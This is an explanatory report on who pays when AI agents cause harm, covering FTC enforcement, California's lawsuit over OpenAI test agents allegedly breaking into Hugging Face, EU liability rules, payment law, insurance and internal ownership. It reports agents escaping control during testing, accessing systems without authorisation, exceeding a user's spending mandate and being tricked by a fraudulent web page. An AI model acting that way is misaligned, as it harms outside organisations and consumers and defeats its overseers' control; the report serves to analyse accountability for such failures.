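His position is also narrower than it sounds. In 2024 he opposed the FTC's case against Rytr, a writing tool that could generate fake reviews, because he thought a provider should answer for a customer's misuse only if it knew or had reason to know of it. The same day, he supported a case against DoNotPay for deceiving consumers about what its AI could do. Brinsa stresses that this is the chairman's stated approach to enforcement, not law.

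*The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, by Zweifel-Keegan, cites reports that the FTC has opened a formal investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI evaluator METR. Ferguson wants to use existing powers before asking for new laws. Because Ferguson stresses audit trails so heavily, Zweifel-Keegan expects companies to need detailed logs of who authorised a task and what limits applied.

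Hacking law is harder to apply. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee that an agent's actions aren't independent of its creators, but that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to people who access a computer intentionally. If an agent breaks into a system and nobody at the company meant it to, prosecutors may be unable to prove that anyone had the required intent. A victim could still sue for negligence, which requires carelessness instead of intent.

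### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the July incident at Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. It calls the incident "entirely foreseeable", and foreseeability is the question that section 1714.46 leaves open. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing and gave investigators little information about those events.

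California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on two older laws, one against unfair business practices and one against public nuisances (conditions that endanger the community). Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state also wants the court to restore money that people and organisations lost and to fine each responsible defendant $2,500 per violation (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

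The penalty would depend on how the court counted violations. If it counted each of 80 incidents once, a single defendant would owe $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it counted each misled customer and found a million of them, the penalty would be $2.5 billion.

OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson said the company had published a technical report and a separate independent report, notified affected organisations, strengthened its safeguards and continued to work with the Attorney General's office. The court has not yet decided whether any of the allegations are true.

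PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026) observes that a company pays for its own clean-up when another company's test agents break in. According to the complaint, organisations should not have to pay to protect themselves from unsafe experiments. However, Hugging Face isn't the plaintiff, and penalties would go to the government. Hugging Face would get money from this case only if the court ordered OpenAI to restore its losses. Otherwise, it could bring its own suit.

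### Proposals in Congress

The proposed SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. The bill is still a discussion draft from two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and one Republican, Celeste Maloy. The sponsors' November announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), emphasises civil penalties and doesn't mention the liability clause. Under the announced outline, states could adopt stronger protections, so California could keep its own rule.

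Much depends on who counts as "third parties". Hugging Face presumably would, because it was outside OpenAI's tests. PocketOS might not, because it chose to use Cursor and its model, but the drivers who arrived to collect cars might. Congress would also have to decide what happens when a developer's customer gives an agent far too much access.

The main argument for a clause that makes the developer pay is that the developer can improve a model for everyone at once, whereas an outsider has no say in how anyone builds or uses it. The main argument against it is that the developer often can't see the customer's credentials or backups. A retailer might also be slower to set a daily cap if it knew Anthropic or OpenAI would pay for its agent's mistakes. Splitting the loss by fault would reduce this problem but make cases slower and more expensive, because the parties would have to prove who controlled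 what.

Representative Lori Trahan's proposed CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Several senators from both parties have called for civil and criminal liability for both makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

### The EU's product liability rules

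The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 law and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Liability is strict, so an injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless.

An ordinary person could find it nearly impossible to prove a defect in a language model. The directive therefore lets a court order the maker to disclose evidence, and the court must presume a defect if the maker refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. A maker can't use a contract to escape liability to the injured person, and it remains responsible for defects caused by its own later updates.

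Under the directive, however, people can claim only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of data they don't use for work. Companies can't claim, and neither can people whose only loss is financial.

The directive would therefore not cover several examples from earlier sections. PocketOS is a company that lost business data, and a wrongly refused $60 refund is a purely financial loss. A patient in the EU injured by a faulty prescription agent could claim, and so could a family whose home assistant deleted their photographs. But according to the directive's introductory text, people who can restore their data from a backup for free may have suffered no material loss, so a working rollback can reduce what a maker owes.

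The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make negligence claims easier, but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss the gaps this left, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility among the companies that contribute to an AI system. Until the EU fills those gaps, people with purely financial losses will mostly have to rely on each country's contract and negligence laws.

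### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act imposes duties that apply before any harm occurs and leaves compensation to other laws. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used for hiring, credit scoring or deciding whether to grant or reclaim welfare benefits. That last category would cover a scheme like Robodebt, but the refund agent probably doesn't count as high-risk.

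Makers of high-risk systems must build them to record events automatically and to let people oversee and stop them. Deployers, the Act's term for organisations that use these systems, must follow the maker's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must also monitor the system, suspend it if it appears to create a serious risk, and keep the logs they control for at least six months.

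These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In 2026, EU legislators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. A company that breaks them could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (or whichever is lower, for small companies).

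Fines don't compensate injured people, but the Act could help them indirectly. Under the Product Liability Directive, courts presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the harm in question. A maker that left out the required logs or stop function might therefore have to prove that its product wasn't defective. The oversight duty also gives employees some protection against being blamed for failures they had little control over, because a deployer that appointed an untrained overseer would itself have broken the law.

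### When a consumer's own agent pays

When a consumer's AI agent makes a mistake while shopping or sending money, the first legal issue is whether the consumer authorised the payment. *Can You Get Your Money Back* (Bramwell, 2026) describes the legal protections for such mistakes as "murky". They are murky because legislators wrote the rules for people and stolen cards.

Under American law, a consumer's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card is at most $50. For a debit card or bank transfer, the limit is $50 if the consumer reports a lost or stolen card within two business days and up to $500 after that. The consumer can lose more by not reporting an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of receiving the statement that shows it.

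The federal rule on electronic transfers defines an unauthorised transfer as one made without authority by "a person other than the consumer" and from which the consumer gains nothing. An AI agent isn't legally a person, so a bank could argue that the consumer made the payment with a tool, as with a banking app. The bank could also compare the agent to a friend who borrows a debit card to buy milk and buys a television instead. The consumer generally bears that loss, because transfers by someone the consumer gave the card to count as authorised until the consumer tells the bank otherwise.

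A chargeback is a different protection, in which the consumer's bank takes a card payment back from the shop. It can help if the shop never delivers, sends the wrong item or charges twice. But if the agent orders a size 12 instead of a size 10 and the shop sends a size 12, the shop has done nothing wrong.

| What happens | Who probably bears the loss in the United States |
|---|---|
| A thief uses stolen card details | The bank or the shop, apart from up to $50 on a credit card |
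| The agent orders the wrong size | The consumer, unless the shop accepts returns |
| The shop charges the agent twice | The shop, after a chargeback |
| The agent sends money to the wrong bank account | The consumer, unless the recipient returns it |
| A fraudulent web page tricks the agent into paying | Unclear |

The last case is unclear because the law treats two similar frauds differently. A transfer is unauthorised if a criminal steals a consumer's login and sends the money, but usually authorised if the criminal persuades the consumer to send it. A web page that misleads an agent resembles the second fraud, except that no human was deceived, and also the first, because the consumer never chose to pay the criminal. In Britain, banks must reimburse many victims of the second kind of fraud, up to £85,000, but that rule covers only fraud, so it wouldn't help with an agent's own mistake.

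Contract law offers little help either. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every American state has adopted, allows software to form a binding contract even if no person reviewed it. It also lets people cancel some mistakes they make while dealing with someone else's software, if that software gave them no chance to correct the mistake. A shopper who types 11 instead of 1 on a shop's website may therefore be able to cancel the order, but may not if their own agent ordered 11.

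EU consumers can cancel most online purchases within 14 days for any reason. The exceptions include perishable food, custom-made goods and hotel bookings for specific dates, so a user whose agent books a hotel for the wrong weekend could still have to pay the full price.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, is meant to make such disputes easier to settle by keeping a digitally signed record, called a "mandate", of what the user approved. If the mandate permits running shoes for up to $120 and the agent buys a $400 coat, the user has good evidence that the purchase went beyond the instructions. The mandate doesn't establish whether the shop, the bank or the agent's supplier should absorb the $400. Until the law or the card companies' rules settle that, a consumer can reduce the risk by giving the agent a separate card with a low limit.

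### Contracts that limit liability

A retailer that pays for its agent's mistakes may try to recover the money from its suppliers, but its contracts will often prevent this. Suppliers of business software commonly limit their total liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months and exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. Many AI suppliers also require customers to check the output.

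Suppose the retailer pays $2,000 a month for its refund agent, which makes the cap $24,000. The clearance mistake costs $48,000 over ten days, and 200 hours of repair work at $30 an hour adds $6,000. Even if the retailer proved that the supplier was entirely at fault, it would still lose $30,000. The cap doesn't bind customers who never signed that contract, so they can claim their full losses from the retailer. The retailer can then recover only part of that money from the supplier.

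The supplier has a reasonable case for the cap. It may earn $24,000 a year from a customer that lets the agent pay out $60,000 a day, and it doesn't control the retailer's limits or policy pages. Without a cap, it would have to charge much more or refuse to let the agent make payments. The retailer could instead ask for a higher cap on a few losses the supplier can prevent, such as duplicate payments caused by its software. It could also require the supplier to keep logs, give notice before changing the model and help investigate mistakes.

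The retailer may be able to recover some of the money from the customers it overpaid. Courts in many countries let a payer reclaim money paid by mistake, even if they were careless. But a customer who spent the refund in good faith on something they wouldn't otherwise have bought may have a defence, and few retailers would sue 800 customers for $60 each.

### What insurers exclude

Insurance could cover part of the remaining loss, but many older policies don't mention AI. A retailer may assume that its policy covers an agent's mistake, while the insurer regards the mistake as a risk it never priced. Insurers called a similar problem with computer attacks "silent cyber".

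Some insurers have begun to exclude AI explicitly. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional generative AI exclusions that they could add to general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes. It could apply to almost any claim involving AI, so a retailer should check for such an exclusion whenever it renews a policy.

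Insurers are especially worried about errors that affect many customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 retailers, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects to pay $10 million a year and will very rarely pay more than $20 million. If all the retailers use the same model and a single fault affects them all once a century, the average is still $10 million a year, but the insurer has to pay $1 billion in the year the fault occurs. It can reduce this risk by limiting how many customers depend on one model, if it can find out which model each of them uses.

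Other insurers sell policies for AI. Munich Re has offered cover for AI that performs worse than promised since 2018, and Armilla began selling cover for AI errors through the Lloyd's of London market in 2025. Doctronic has said that its malpractice insurance covers its AI in the Utah prescription pilot. Such insurers can reward safer designs with lower premiums, as fire insurers do for buildings with sprinklers. However, they have few past claims to base prices on, and a policy may not pay if the retailer has changed the model or loosened the limits since buying the policy.

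### Naming an owner inside the organisation

Laws, contracts and insurance mostly divide the cost after the damage. Singapore's voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026, deals with responsibility in advance. It recommends limiting an agent's risks from the start, making people meaningfully accountable, using technical controls, and helping users act responsibly. For accountability, it recommends that organisations divide duties clearly among their decision-makers, product teams, security staff and users, and cover outside suppliers in contracts.

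The retailer could apply this by naming one person as the owner of each class of action:

| Class of action | Owner | Who can halt it |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds | Head of customer service | Any clerk on duty |
| Customer emails | Head of customer service | Any clerk on duty |
| Stock changes | Warehouse manager | Any shift supervisor |
| Changes to the model, instructions or permissions | Head of technology | The engineer on call |

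The owner decides what the agent may do without approval and answers for that decision. The audit record of the shirt refund, for example, includes the name of the manager who exempted refunds under $100 from approval. An owner without power over the limits would take the blame for damage they had little power to prevent, so the head of customer service must be able to lower the refund cap even if another department wants faster payments.

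More people should be allowed to halt the agent than to restart it. If a clerk stops refunds for an hour by mistake, about 83 customers wait a little longer. But if a clerk notices a real fault and has to find a director before halting the agent, it keeps paying refunds, much as Knight Capital's software kept trading. The retailer should let any clerk on duty halt refunds, allow only the owner to restart them, and not punish clerks for honest false alarms.

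The owner also needs a budget for repairs. If the retailer expects one mistake a year on the scale of the clearance error, it should set aside about $54,000 annually, or 15 cents for each of the agent's 365,000 refunds. The department that saves money by using the agent should contribute this amount, because otherwise it will record the savings while someone else pays for the mistakes.

With that budget, the owner can compensate people before the retailer settles with its supplier or insurer. If a wrong $60 charge makes a customer's rent payment fail, for example, the owner can return the $60, pay the bank's $35 fee and write to the landlord the same day, even if the retailer and its supplier spend the next six months disputing who was at fault.
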